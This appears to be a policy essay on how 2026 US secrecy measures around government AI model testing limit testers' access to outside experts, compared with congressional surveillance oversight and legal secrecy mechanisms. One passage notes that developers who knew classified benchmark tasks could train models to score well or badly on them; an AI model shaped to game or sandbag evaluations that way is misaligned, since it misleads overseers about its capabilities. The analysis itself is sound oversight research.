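A company can agree to let another expert see its secrets, but its consent is not enough when the government imposes the secrecy. During 2026 the Trump administration classified part of its AI testing, told its main testing center to stop publishing assessments, and withheld from the public its rules for reviewing new models. No published document forbids the center's testers from consulting outside experts, but these measures probably leave them with fewer people who can see enough of the work to help, and make them less certain about what they may ask.

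### What the June 2026 executive order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models before release.

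The measuring process is a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. A model that scores above some threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define this term. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The officials who design the process must consult NIST, the testing center's parent body, but the order does not require the director to consult NIST about individual models. It does not mention the center at all.

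Classifying the tasks and results excludes experts without clearance. The order still lets officials share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it does not specify who decides what is appropriate or whether researchers would get the full assessment. Researchers can't judge the quality of a test from a score alone.

The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. This part of the order doesn't make a model's biology answers secret, so it doesn't keep a tester from asking a virologist about them, though other classification rules might.

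Under the voluntary framework, a company can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order makes this access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements, among others. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The shorter 30-day window probably makes it harder to consult experts, because getting a security clearance can take months and an expert without one may be unable to help until the model is out.

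### Why some of this should be secret

The administration had opposed most AI regulation. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the administration's change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves and at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A detailed assessment of such a model might describe working attacks on flaws that software makers have not yet fixed in programs that hospitals or banks use.

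The benchmark's tasks are also worth hiding, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on those particular tasks. The score would then no longer show what the model can do in general.

The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Each outside expert who keeps a copy of a test transcript gives attackers another place to steal it from. This is a good reason to give experts access on a government computer instead of sending them files, but a weaker reason not to consult them at all.

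The security case for secrecy is strongest for the attacks themselves and the exact tasks. It is weaker for general rules, such as which kinds of models the government reviews or how a tester may get permission to consult someone. An attacker would learn little from these rules, and publishing them would let outside researchers know what help they may give.

### The halt to published assessments

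A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented the order. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources said the officials behind the halt included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown. The same article, carried by Hindustan Times, also reported the instruction to take down the center's May announcement.

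The same sources said the center was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, which suggests its testers could still consult specialists elsewhere in government. But they lost, at least for the time being, the advice that comes from publishing. When a testing body publishes its methods and results, researchers it doesn't know can point out a badly designed task or a scoring mistake. In September 2025, for example, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone could read and criticize. The reported halt is evidence that outside researchers could no longer critique new assessments in this way, but the effect on the quality of the center's work is an inference.

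Analysts told the *Journal* that the center was unlikely to keep sharing findings with researchers if security agencies got more control. A national security memorandum that the White House published the same week as the order gave this prediction some support, because a section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center.

The center may not have stopped publishing entirely. An August press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), describes it as having stopped publishing on "content manipulation", wording that suggests it had released other recent material that omitted the subject. In November, the Associated Press still described the center as no longer publishing its research. Officials had finished the framework by then, but the order also requires them to maintain the benchmark, so they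 may consider implementation still under way.

AI companies do not seem to have asked for the halt. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI had talked with officials about the importance of preserving the center's power. In early June OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had its own reasons to support the center. Analysts thought the new process could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials judged their models too risky, and a civilian center that companies already knew may have seemed easier to deal with. OpenAI's support is not evidence that it would let the center's testers show its models' answers to outside experts.

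### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but at least one senator had written earlier. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center resume publishing, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd (2026) argued in the letter that the country would increasingly need both public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI. He sent a copy to the director of the NSA, which the order had just put in charge of deciding which models to cover.

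Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, mainly about its control over who may use advanced models. In June, the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of another model after talks with officials. The senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked for an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

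The form of the answer would affect whom the senators could consult. They could show an unclassified response to any university researcher or former tester, but only people with clearances could help them with the classified annex. If officials put most of the substance in the annex, the senators would be better informed but have fewer people to ask about it.

On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The security argument is weaker here, since a report on which political questions a chatbot avoids would do little to help someone plan a cyberattack. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework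 two months later.

### The secret framework and the lawsuit over it

Officials completed the framework on July 31, a day before the deadline. The White House went over it with industry staff on August 4 and planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication, so researchers outside the process had no text to comment on.

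Some details reached the press anyway, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief from the lawsuit over the text, summarizes them. According to these reports, the framework applies only to closed-source models, meaning those whose developers do not release them to download and modify. During the 30-day review, the model would be held in a high-security environment that logs every user, and the company's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

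If those accounts are right, the review could involve a good mix of government specialists. But a tester who wants to know why a model behaved strangely might find it harder to talk to the engineers who built it. The log could also make testers more careful about consulting a colleague, although that is speculation. But it would help officials admit extra experts and still keep track of who has seen the model.

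It's unclear how much of the framework is classified. In August an unnamed White House official, quoted in the brief, implied that the framework was not classified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy made a similar argument from the text of the order, which calls for classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework.

The first documents arrived in mid-September and ran to 132 pages, but officials had redacted almost everything. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the involvement of Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency." Her point about mistakes resembles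 the argument for consulting outsiders, who can catch errors in the rules only if they can read them.

In a letter of October 30, the government refused to release the framework or any other record from a further search, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government's claim that the framework contains classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. Officials may have classified some or all of the text after that comment, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed for its November 6 article.

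The government's index of the withheld records shows that some outsiders get access to unreleased models. It lists 28 records, mostly emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The officials chose these partners from the companies' confidential customer lists. The partners may well include capable security teams, but under the order their access is meant to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure. There is no public evidence that a government tester may ask them for a second opinion.

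The refusal itself does not stop testers from consulting anyone. Freedom of information law covers only what an agency must give to members of the public who ask, so the agency can withhold a document from them and still show it to a suitably cleared specialist.

### The reporting line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center reported informally to the White House. The AP's November article, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), does not identify the office involved, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. NIST's director was also serving as the center's acting director. One director had lost the job in April within days of starting, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

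Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could let politics influence the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the President might bring it more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued more broadly that the administration was presenting decisions about model safety as national security matters that require secrecy. He pointed to Trump's choice of the national intelligence director to lead his new AI task force.

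Neither the former officials nor the critics said that the White House had limited whom testers may consult. The arrangement could still make it less clear who can approve a consultation. Normally a tester would ask a supervisor or NIST's lawyers whether an outside specialist may see a result. With a second, informal chain of command, the tester may also wonder whether the White House would object, and may have no written rule to check. The arrangement could also make consultation easier, because a White House office that wanted better advice could probably get an expert cleared faster than NIST could.

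### What a tester could safely ask

A tester on a classified evaluation might see a model combine three minor software flaws into a break-in and want to know whether a skilled human would have thought of it. If the tester is allowed to share the transcript with a cleared specialist at the NSA or a national laboratory, the specialist can read all of it and give an informed answer.

The tester could ask an uncleared university researcher only a general question, such as whether people often combine flaws of that type. Even that could disclose classified information if the researcher can infer from it that the technique is on the benchmark or that an unreleased model has mastered it. The tester may have internal guidance on which questions are allowed, but none is public. A researcher who has never seen the test also can't warn the tester that the task was unrealistic or that the model was given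 too much help, even if they can answer the question.

These difficulties follow from how classification works. Neither the *Journal* nor the Associated Press described a tester who had dropped a question because of them. They are still plausible, because a tester could lose a clearance or a job for asking the wrong question, but may never find out if they ask nobody and misjudge a result.

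## Where the congressional and AI cases match and where they differ

In both cases, an overseer may have to judge secret material without the person who understands it best. This was a much greater handicap for Senator Rockefeller, who had no independent way to examine the surveillance program in 2003, than it would be for government AI testers, who run their own experiments and can ask specialists in other agencies. The restriction is also better documented in Rockefeller's case. He wrote at the time that he could not consult staff or counsel, but no public document establishes a general ban on AI testers consulting outside experts.

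### The cases side by side

The table compares Rockefeller's position in 2003 with that of a tester at the US government's testing center in 2026.

| Point of comparison | Rockefeller | Government AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the limit | The White House, whose program he was reviewing | The company, by contract, and the government, by law and classification |
| Legal force | Mostly custom and White House insistence, on top of the classification rules | A criminal statute on trade secrets, the classification rules and largely unpublished contracts |
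| Own expertise | Neither a technician nor a lawyer, by his own account | A specialist, but not in every field the tests cover |
| Direct testing | None; officials described the program to him | Yes, often on a model without its usual safeguards |
| Colleagues with access | Three other committee leaders at his 2003 briefings | Fellow testers and evaluators from other agencies |
| Power to refuse the terms | He could skip the briefing and learn nothing | The center can reject a contract, but the company can then withhold its model |
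| Known limit on outside advice | No staff or counsel | Unknown |

### Who sets the terms and who can refuse them

In 2003 the White House ran the program, decided who could know about it and received Rockefeller's complaint, so it could control how well informed its critic was. Control over AI testing is more divided. A company protects its secrets, but Congress wrote the Trade Secrets Act and the administration decides what to classify. If a government lawyer stops a tester from calling a virologist, the company may not have objected to the call. A limit on a tester is therefore weaker evidence that the party under review wants to avoid scrutiny.

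The tester has more to lose by breaking the rules than Rockefeller did, but also has a clearer way to get an exception, since a company can agree to share its own trade secrets. Only the people Rockefeller was complaining to could lift his restriction.

The center also negotiates before it sees a model, so it can ask for a clause that admits outside specialists. Its bargaining position isn't strong. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the center lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to grant it had not passed. Testing is voluntary, so a company that disliked the clause could withhold its model until release. But all five major US developers had joined by then, and a company might not want to be the only one to leave.

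A senator has more personal independence than a tester. The administration could ignore Rockefeller but not fire him. Collin Burns lost his job as the center's director after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Tom's Hardware. Testers who saw this might hesitate to press for an adviser the White House would dislike, although there is no public evidence that any have.

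### The argument for comparing them

The case for treating the two situations as alike rests on four premises:

1. The overseer needs knowledge that they lack.
2. The limit keeps them from people who have it.
3. The party under review benefits from the gap.
4. Someone later cites the review as reassurance.

If all four hold, the review gives the public less assurance than it seems to, and the party under review has little reason to improve it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

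Rockefeller's case fits well because he lacked legal and technical knowledge, could not consult the people who had it, and later heard the administration cite its briefings as a sign that Congress had accepted the program. The benefit to the White House is less clear. The White House avoided an informed objection from Congress for a while, but the same secrecy hid errors in its legal analysis, which nearly led the Justice Department's leaders to resign in 2004.

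It is unclear how much any limit keeps AI testers from people with the knowledge they need. The center does work with a private company, Scale AI, on test design. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, the company's set of test tasks, which is meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. But someone can write good chemistry questions without seeing an unreleased model's answers, so DualChem doesn't establish whether a tester may show those answers to a chemist.

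A confidentiality term in a private contract can affect what outside experts know even when it doesn't prevent anyone from consulting them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built the mathematics test FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the test in November 2024 but got it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. It later promised that all future contributors would get clear information about sponsorship and data access from the start, which suggests that some earlier ones had not. Epoch could consult mathematicians throughout, but some of them might have helped on different terms if they had known about OpenAI's funding.

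An AI company can gain or lose from a tester's ignorance. If the tester overlooks a real danger, the company can release its product sooner, but if the tester mistakes a useless answer from the model for a dangerous one, the company may face a delay that a good biologist could have prevented. A company also has reasons to want serious flaws found before customers or criminals find them. The White House had less to gain from Rockefeller getting advice, since a lawyer was more likely to give him new objections than to resolve the ones he had.

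The last premise, that someone cites the review as reassurance, is plausible for AI but has less evidence. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but gave no results. Similarly, President Bush said in 2005 that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Both counts measure activity, not how much the overseers understood. But Bush was defending a disputed program, while NIST did not claim that the evaluations showed any model to be safe.

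AI companies rely on test results when they decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. That warning concerns tests in general and isn't evidence that a company has relied on a government review whose testers lacked advice they needed.

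### Whether specialists need outside advice

The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI testers already have much of what Rockefeller was asking for, which was independent technical expertise. Rockefeller could only ask officials about the program and decide whether to believe them. A tester can give a model the same task ten times, remove a hint, compare the result with an older model's, and read each step.

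Rockefeller could question the people under review, but he could not check their answers. The nonprofit METR could do both with Anthropic because it could test Claude Opus 4.6 directly. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that the model completes half the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out tasks that anyone could read online. Anthropic might have trained the model on those public tasks, so METR asked, and Anthropic said it had not. METR also ran some simple checks on the tasks behind most of the difference and found no sign that the model had memorized them.

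Government testers can also get help from the National Security Agency, the national laboratories and other agencies. If the first few independent reviewers catch most flaws, adding a professor to a good government team helps less than giving Rockefeller his first lawyer would have. The objection is right about this, so a limit on outside consultation probably did more damage in his case than a similar limit would do in AI testing.

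The claim that testers never need outside help is weaker, because a frontier model test covers fields as different as network intrusion, virology and chemical weapons, and nobody is an expert in all of them. A computer intrusion specialist judging a model's virology answer can repeat the question, but that shows only whether the model gives the same answer again, not whether the answer is right.

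Expertise can be narrow even within one field. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A number theorist would presumably struggle to check a geometry problem at that level. The government may still employ the right specialist for a given question, in which case the tester does not need to consult anyone outside government. The more fields the questions cover, the more likely it is that the government lacks a specialist for some of them, but there is no public count of how often that happens.

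### Errors in tests that experts built

Even specialists can build a faulty test in their own field. In 2026, OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR each reported serious errors in a widely used AI test or measurement of their own.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to measure whether models can fix real software problems. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it audited 138 of them, chosen because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one problem, the scoring test required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model that fixed the software correctly but chose another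 name would fail.

OpenAI picked problems that models had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set of 500. But about 82 of the problems it picked were flawed, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

FrontierMath had a similar history. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Second reviewers of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and Epoch AI estimated at the original release that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

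METR's error was in its statistics. To estimate a time horizon, it fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve-fitting software penalized steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR fixed the mistake on March 3, 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Several people at METR check any test run that looks like cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but reading the runs would not have revealed a problem in the later calculation.

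OpenAI and Epoch found the errors in their own tests. METR corrected its own mistake, though its account doesn't record who first noticed it. These cases support further checking more than they support asking outsiders. Experts had already approved the SWE-bench and FrontierMath problems, so a quick expert review, such as ten minutes with a professor, may achieve little and give a tester false confidence. The later reviews found more errors partly because they were more thorough. OpenAI doubled the number of reviewers and focused on problems that looked suspicious, while Epoch checked the whole set instead of a sample.

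In some other cases, outsiders have caught problems that a test's builders missed. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, built by Scale AI. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Scale also built DualChem. DualChem may not have the same problems, but the audit is a good reason for someone other than Scale to check it.

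A single reader can sometimes be enough to find an error. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer noticed that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, which apparently nobody had reported before. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula and thanked him.

Outsiders can also change how a score is interpreted without finding a broken test. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Maintainers know what their projects need, and a tester cannot learn this from a passing score. Of these examples, this one best supports outside consultation because it required people with particular knowledge, not just a more careful second look.

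Advice also works better when both sides can see the data and answer each other. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst showed that four growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR staff replied that the post had misdescribed how they calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and the analyst agreed. The post criticized several of METR's modelling choices but didn't mention the fitting mistake, so an able outsider with the data can still miss an error.

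Most of these outsiders could help because the material was public. A tester working on a secret model must first suspect a problem, then identify the right person to consult, then get permission to ask. Private consultation can therefore only partly replace publication, even under generous terms.

### An ambiguous biology result

The terms of secrecy could matter a great deal. Suppose a tester asks an unreleased model why a harmless laboratory virus won't grow and how to fix it, and the model suggests an unusual change to the procedure. The scoring software marks the suggestion as a failure because it isn't in the answer key. The tester, whose background is in computer security, can't tell whether it is a mistake or a solution that the test's writers overlooked. If the suggestion works, the model is better at biology than its score shows.

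The tester might be working under any of three sets of terms, all invented for this example:

- **Strict:** the company's contract makes everything the model writes confidential and allows only named staff at the center to see it.
- **Permissive:** the contract protects access to the model but not its answers, much like the contract for NIST's ARIA chatbot tests.
- **Classified:** the government classifies the test and the answers, and the company agrees to let any suitably cleared official see them.

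| Person asked | Strict terms | Permissive terms | Classified terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague at the center | "Is this answer right?", with the full transcript, if the contract names the colleague | The same question, with the full transcript | The same question, if the colleague has clearance and a need to know |
| Government laboratory scientist | A general question about the method, until the company agrees to add the scientist | "Would this fix work?", with the full transcript | The same question and transcript on a secure system, if the scientist has clearance and a need to know |
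| University virologist | A general question that doesn't reveal the model's answer | "Would this fix work?", with the answer and the company's name removed, if it is safe to share | A general question that reveals nothing classified |

The general question is much less useful than it looks. The tester might ask the virologist whether changing the temperature ever helps a virus like this one grow. The virologist could honestly answer, "Sometimes, depending on the strain," but the tester would still not know whether the model had chosen the right temperature for the right reason. With the transcript, the virologist could see whether the model had correctly ruled out other causes or had recommended a step that would kill the cells. Under the strict terms, the tester would probably do best to ask the company to add a laboratory scientist to the list, rather than keep rewording the question for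 the university.

Even when a contract allows a tester to consult an outside expert, sharing the model's answer may be risky. This virus is harmless, but in another test a correct answer could help someone grow a dangerous one. To deal with that risk, the tester might have the virologist read the answer on a government computer instead of emailing it.

Under the classified terms, the result depends mostly on who works at the government laboratories. If one has a cleared virologist who knows the technique, the tester loses very little by excluding the university. If only two or three academic groups use the technique, the laboratory scientist may be as unsure as the tester. The center could try to get an academic cleared, but that can take months.

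The laboratory could also try the model's suggestion on the harmless virus. The experiment might answer the question without anyone outside the government seeing the transcript, an option Rockefeller never had for the surveillance program. But it could take several weeks, which might use up the 30-day window for early access under the White House framework.

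## How people bound by secrecy can still get advice

Congress, the courts and European regulators have devised ways to let one more person see a secret without making it public. Most depend on approving a named adviser in advance and being able to punish leaks. They tend to fail when the party under review controls the approval, or when the approved adviser lacks the right expertise.

### Notes and consultation among the eight

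Letting members of the Gang of Eight take notes in briefings would be an easy reform. In July 2009 the Congressional Research Service suggested that the intelligence committees could adopt procedures allowing this and letting the eight consult each other more formally. It repeated both ideas in January 2010. The reforms that became law that October included neither, and the Service dropped its list of options from the April 2011 edition of its report.

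A member with notes could compare one briefing with the next or quote an official's exact words in a complaint. The notes would add little risk if they stayed in the committee's secure offices, where Rockefeller kept the copy of his letter. But notes on a legal argument don't help a member who can't tell whether the argument is sound.

Consultation among the eight is also low-risk, because nobody new learns the secret. It could help because a member might never hear what the others had asked. Former officials told the Congressional Research Service that they often briefed members individually, sometimes by secure phone, and it was unclear whether the eight had ever requested a joint briefing. But eight politicians can all lack the same knowledge. Harman attended briefings for almost three years without suspecting a conflict with the surveillance law, and talking to other members who had no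 lawyer might not have changed that.

The House intelligence committee's 2009 bill would have provided a partial substitute for legal advice by requiring officials to give the committees information about the legal basis of a covert action, including dissenting legal views. A member without counsel would then have known when government lawyers disagreed, and roughly why. Such a requirement helps only if a government lawyer has had the chance to dissent, which took almost two years in the surveillance program.

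### A cleared lawyer or aide

One of the Congressional Research Service's options would have replaced the Gang of Eight with the Gang of Four and allowed those four committee leaders to consult staff and the party leaders. They could also have informed their full committees when they thought it appropriate. None of the options would have given each of the eight a lawyer or aide, but this one came closest.

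Kathleen Clark proposed that the committees settle the matter through their own rules, without waiting for a new statute. As Point of Order (2011) summarizes her plan, the rules would make clear that the leaders may share a restricted briefing with cleared staff when oversight requires it. She used "counsel" to mean expert advice in general, so a leader could consult an engineer as well as a lawyer. The blog's writer largely agreed with her.

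The committee, not the executive branch, would therefore approve the adviser. Congress already has ways to deter leaks by staff. A May 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service lists security clearances for staff, security offices in both chambers, formal investigations of suspected violations, and a secrecy oath for every member and employee of the House. Giving each of the eight an adviser would raise the number of people in Congress who know about a program from eight to 16, a small increase when hundreds of officials already run it.

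An administration that disliked the rule could respond by telling the leaders less. The rule would also do little for ordinary committee members. POGO says the committees' staff largely reflect the interests of the chair or ranking member, so a member who disagrees with both may have access to the secret but nobody to ask about it. POGO proposes giving each member a staffer, which would address this but would mean telling more people.

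Most members of Congress are not on the intelligence committees, and their aides often can't help them with classified subjects. NOTUS's *‘We Don’t Have the Full Picture’* quotes one senior congressional staffer who asked during a debate on renewing a surveillance law, "How am I supposed to advise my boss on what to do?" House and Senate rules cause part of this problem by limiting which aides can see highly classified information, so Congress could fix some of it without the administration's agreement.

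### Staff at the surveillance court

Congress did give staff a legal right of access in one place, the secret court that approves intelligence wiretaps. The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) lets 12 members of Congress attend any proceeding of that court or of the court that reviews its decisions. The 12 are the Gang of Eight and the chairs and ranking members of the two judiciary committees. Each may designate up to two staff members "to attend on their behalf", under procedures set by the attorney general.

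The Justice Department issued the procedures in November 2024, putting in writing many of the conditions that Harman had complained about in 2006. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected a year later. They wrote that cleared staff routinely keep classified notebooks, which the House and Senate security offices store, and said they knew of no reason staff could not do the same at the court (Grassley and Durbin 2025). They also argued that staff serve as subject experts, so excluding them when their member attended made the hearing harder for the member to follow.

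In April 2026 the department agreed to change the procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls for Clean FISA Extension after Securing Key Transparency Reforms*.

| Condition | Procedures of November 2024 | Change agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | Prohibited | Ban removed |
| Staff attending with their own member | Prohibited | Ban removed |
| Discussing the hearing | Only with the listed members and their designated staff | Also with other cleared people who have a need to know |
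| Staying for the whole hearing | The department could exclude observers from parts of it | Power to exclude removed |
| Asking participants for information or documents | Prohibited | Ban removed |

The change could let a member sit beside a lawyer, take notes and later show them to a cleared engineer. Officials could still use the "need to know" condition to stop the member from consulting the engineer.

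Grassley also had some leverage, because the department made its commitment while the administration was seeking to extend Section 702, which lets the NSA collect foreign targets' communications through American companies. He endorsed an 18-month extension in the same announcement, but it didn't happen in time. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) covered the approaching lapse in June, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described efforts in November to revive the program through a defense bill. The right to attend covers any proceeding of the court, with no mention of Section 702, so it probably survived the lapse.

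Attending the surveillance court may be of little use to members of Congress by itself. In The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*, former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell said that officials often show the court draft applications first and fix the weak parts, so visitors see only the improved version. An unnamed former official feared that members or staff would accidentally leak information. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought few members would find time to attend and that their memories would be unreliable.

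Goitein preferred the 2024 law's rules on transcripts. The government must tell the relevant committees that a transcript exists, generally within 45 days of receiving it or of the matter ending, whichever is later. If a committee asks to read one, the attorney general must arrange it within three business days. A transcript is better than a visit for getting advice because a lawyer can work from the exact words instead of a member's recollection.

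### Outside lawyers who advise the court

The surveillance judges can also consult outsiders. They keep a list of people eligible to serve as an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), an adviser who is not a party to the case. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must normally appoint one.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) appointed a lawyer named Zwillinger to help the court answer what it considered a significant question of interpretation. Security staff at the Justice Department confirmed that he was eligible for access to classified information. The court chose him, but the department whose position he might criticize had a say in whether he could see the material. Judge Kollar-Kotelly had no such system for getting outside advice when she ruled on bulk internet metadata in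 2004.

The 2024 law expanded the system by requiring the court to normally appoint an adviser when it reviews the government's procedures under Section 702. The court should, if possible, choose someone who knows both civil liberties and intelligence collection. But the law also confines these advisers to "the specific issues identified by the court", much as John Yoo asked colleagues isolated legal questions. An adviser who notices a flaw that the judge hasn't asked about may not be able to address it.

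A different provision avoids this problem for wiretap applications that target Americans. It requires the court to designate lawyers to examine the applications for "any material weaknesses, flaws, or other concerns", so the lawyers can look for problems nobody has noticed.

### Protective orders for trade secrets

In ordinary lawsuits, competitors often have to show each other their most valuable secrets. If one software company accuses another of copying its code, somebody has to compare the two programs, and neither company wants the other's engineers to do it. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order that a trade secret be revealed only in a specified way. Such a protective order usually works like this:

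1. One side names an expert it wants to consult and discloses the expert's employer and recent clients.
2. The other side has a fixed time to object, for example because the expert works for a competitor.
3. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.
4. An approved expert signs a promise to obey the order and then inspects the material. For source code, this often means reading it on a computer with no internet connection and printing only short extracts.

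If an expert leaks secrets, a judge can punish them for contempt of court and penalize the side that hired them. Some orders also bar people who have seen the secrets from related work for a year or two, because they can't deliberately forget what they learned.

The owner of the secret can object to the choice of expert but can't veto it. A testing agreement could borrow this rule by letting CAISI name a virologist, giving the company a few days to object, and having someone neutral settle any dispute. The company could get an expert excluded for consulting for a rival, but would have trouble excluding one merely for being critical.

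Time is the main obstacle. If a contract allowed two weeks for objections and another week for negotiation, three weeks of a 30-day testing window could pass before anyone neutral heard the dispute. Conflicts of interest could also be harder to avoid than in most lawsuits, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for competing developers.

### Britain's special advocates

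British courts sometimes hear secret evidence against a person who is not allowed to see it, for example in a deportation case based on intelligence. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer appointed by the government's law officers, then represents that person's interests in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate sees the secret evidence and can argue that the government should disclose more of it or that it proves less than officials claim.

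The special advocate can talk freely to the person and their ordinary lawyers before seeing the secret evidence. Afterwards, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them or with an outside expert. The government learns of the request and can object.

The special advocates have criticized these rules publicly, including in their 2011 response to government plans to use secret hearings more widely. They complained that asking permission could reveal their strategy to their opponent, so they rarely asked. They also said they had no practical ability to call their own evidence, including evidence from independent experts. They could therefore question an intelligence officer's assessment of a terrorist group but could seldom offer another specialist's view.

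Their position resembles Rockefeller's, except that they are lawyers. An overseer can have a clearance, legal training and full access to the evidence and still be unable to judge a claim about, say, the meaning of an intercepted phrase in another language. A lawyer would have helped Rockefeller with the surveillance law, but not necessarily with the technology.

The freedom to consult before seeing the secret is worth copying in AI testing. Before a test begins, a tester could ask several virologists what a good answer would look like and which unusual answers might also be right, without revealing anything about the model. This wouldn't cover answers none of them predicted, but it could reduce how often the tester needs help later. Rockefeller couldn't prepare this way because he didn't know the program existed until officials briefed him.

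### A pool of experts approved in advance

CAISI could also approve outside specialists before a model arrives. It might recruit 40 in fields such as virology, chemistry and network intrusion, check them for conflicts of interest, have them sign secrecy agreements and get security clearances for some of them. Companies would raise any objections when they signed a testing agreement. This is a proposal, and CAISI is not known to work this way, although NIST's AI Consortium already requires members to name everyone who contributes.

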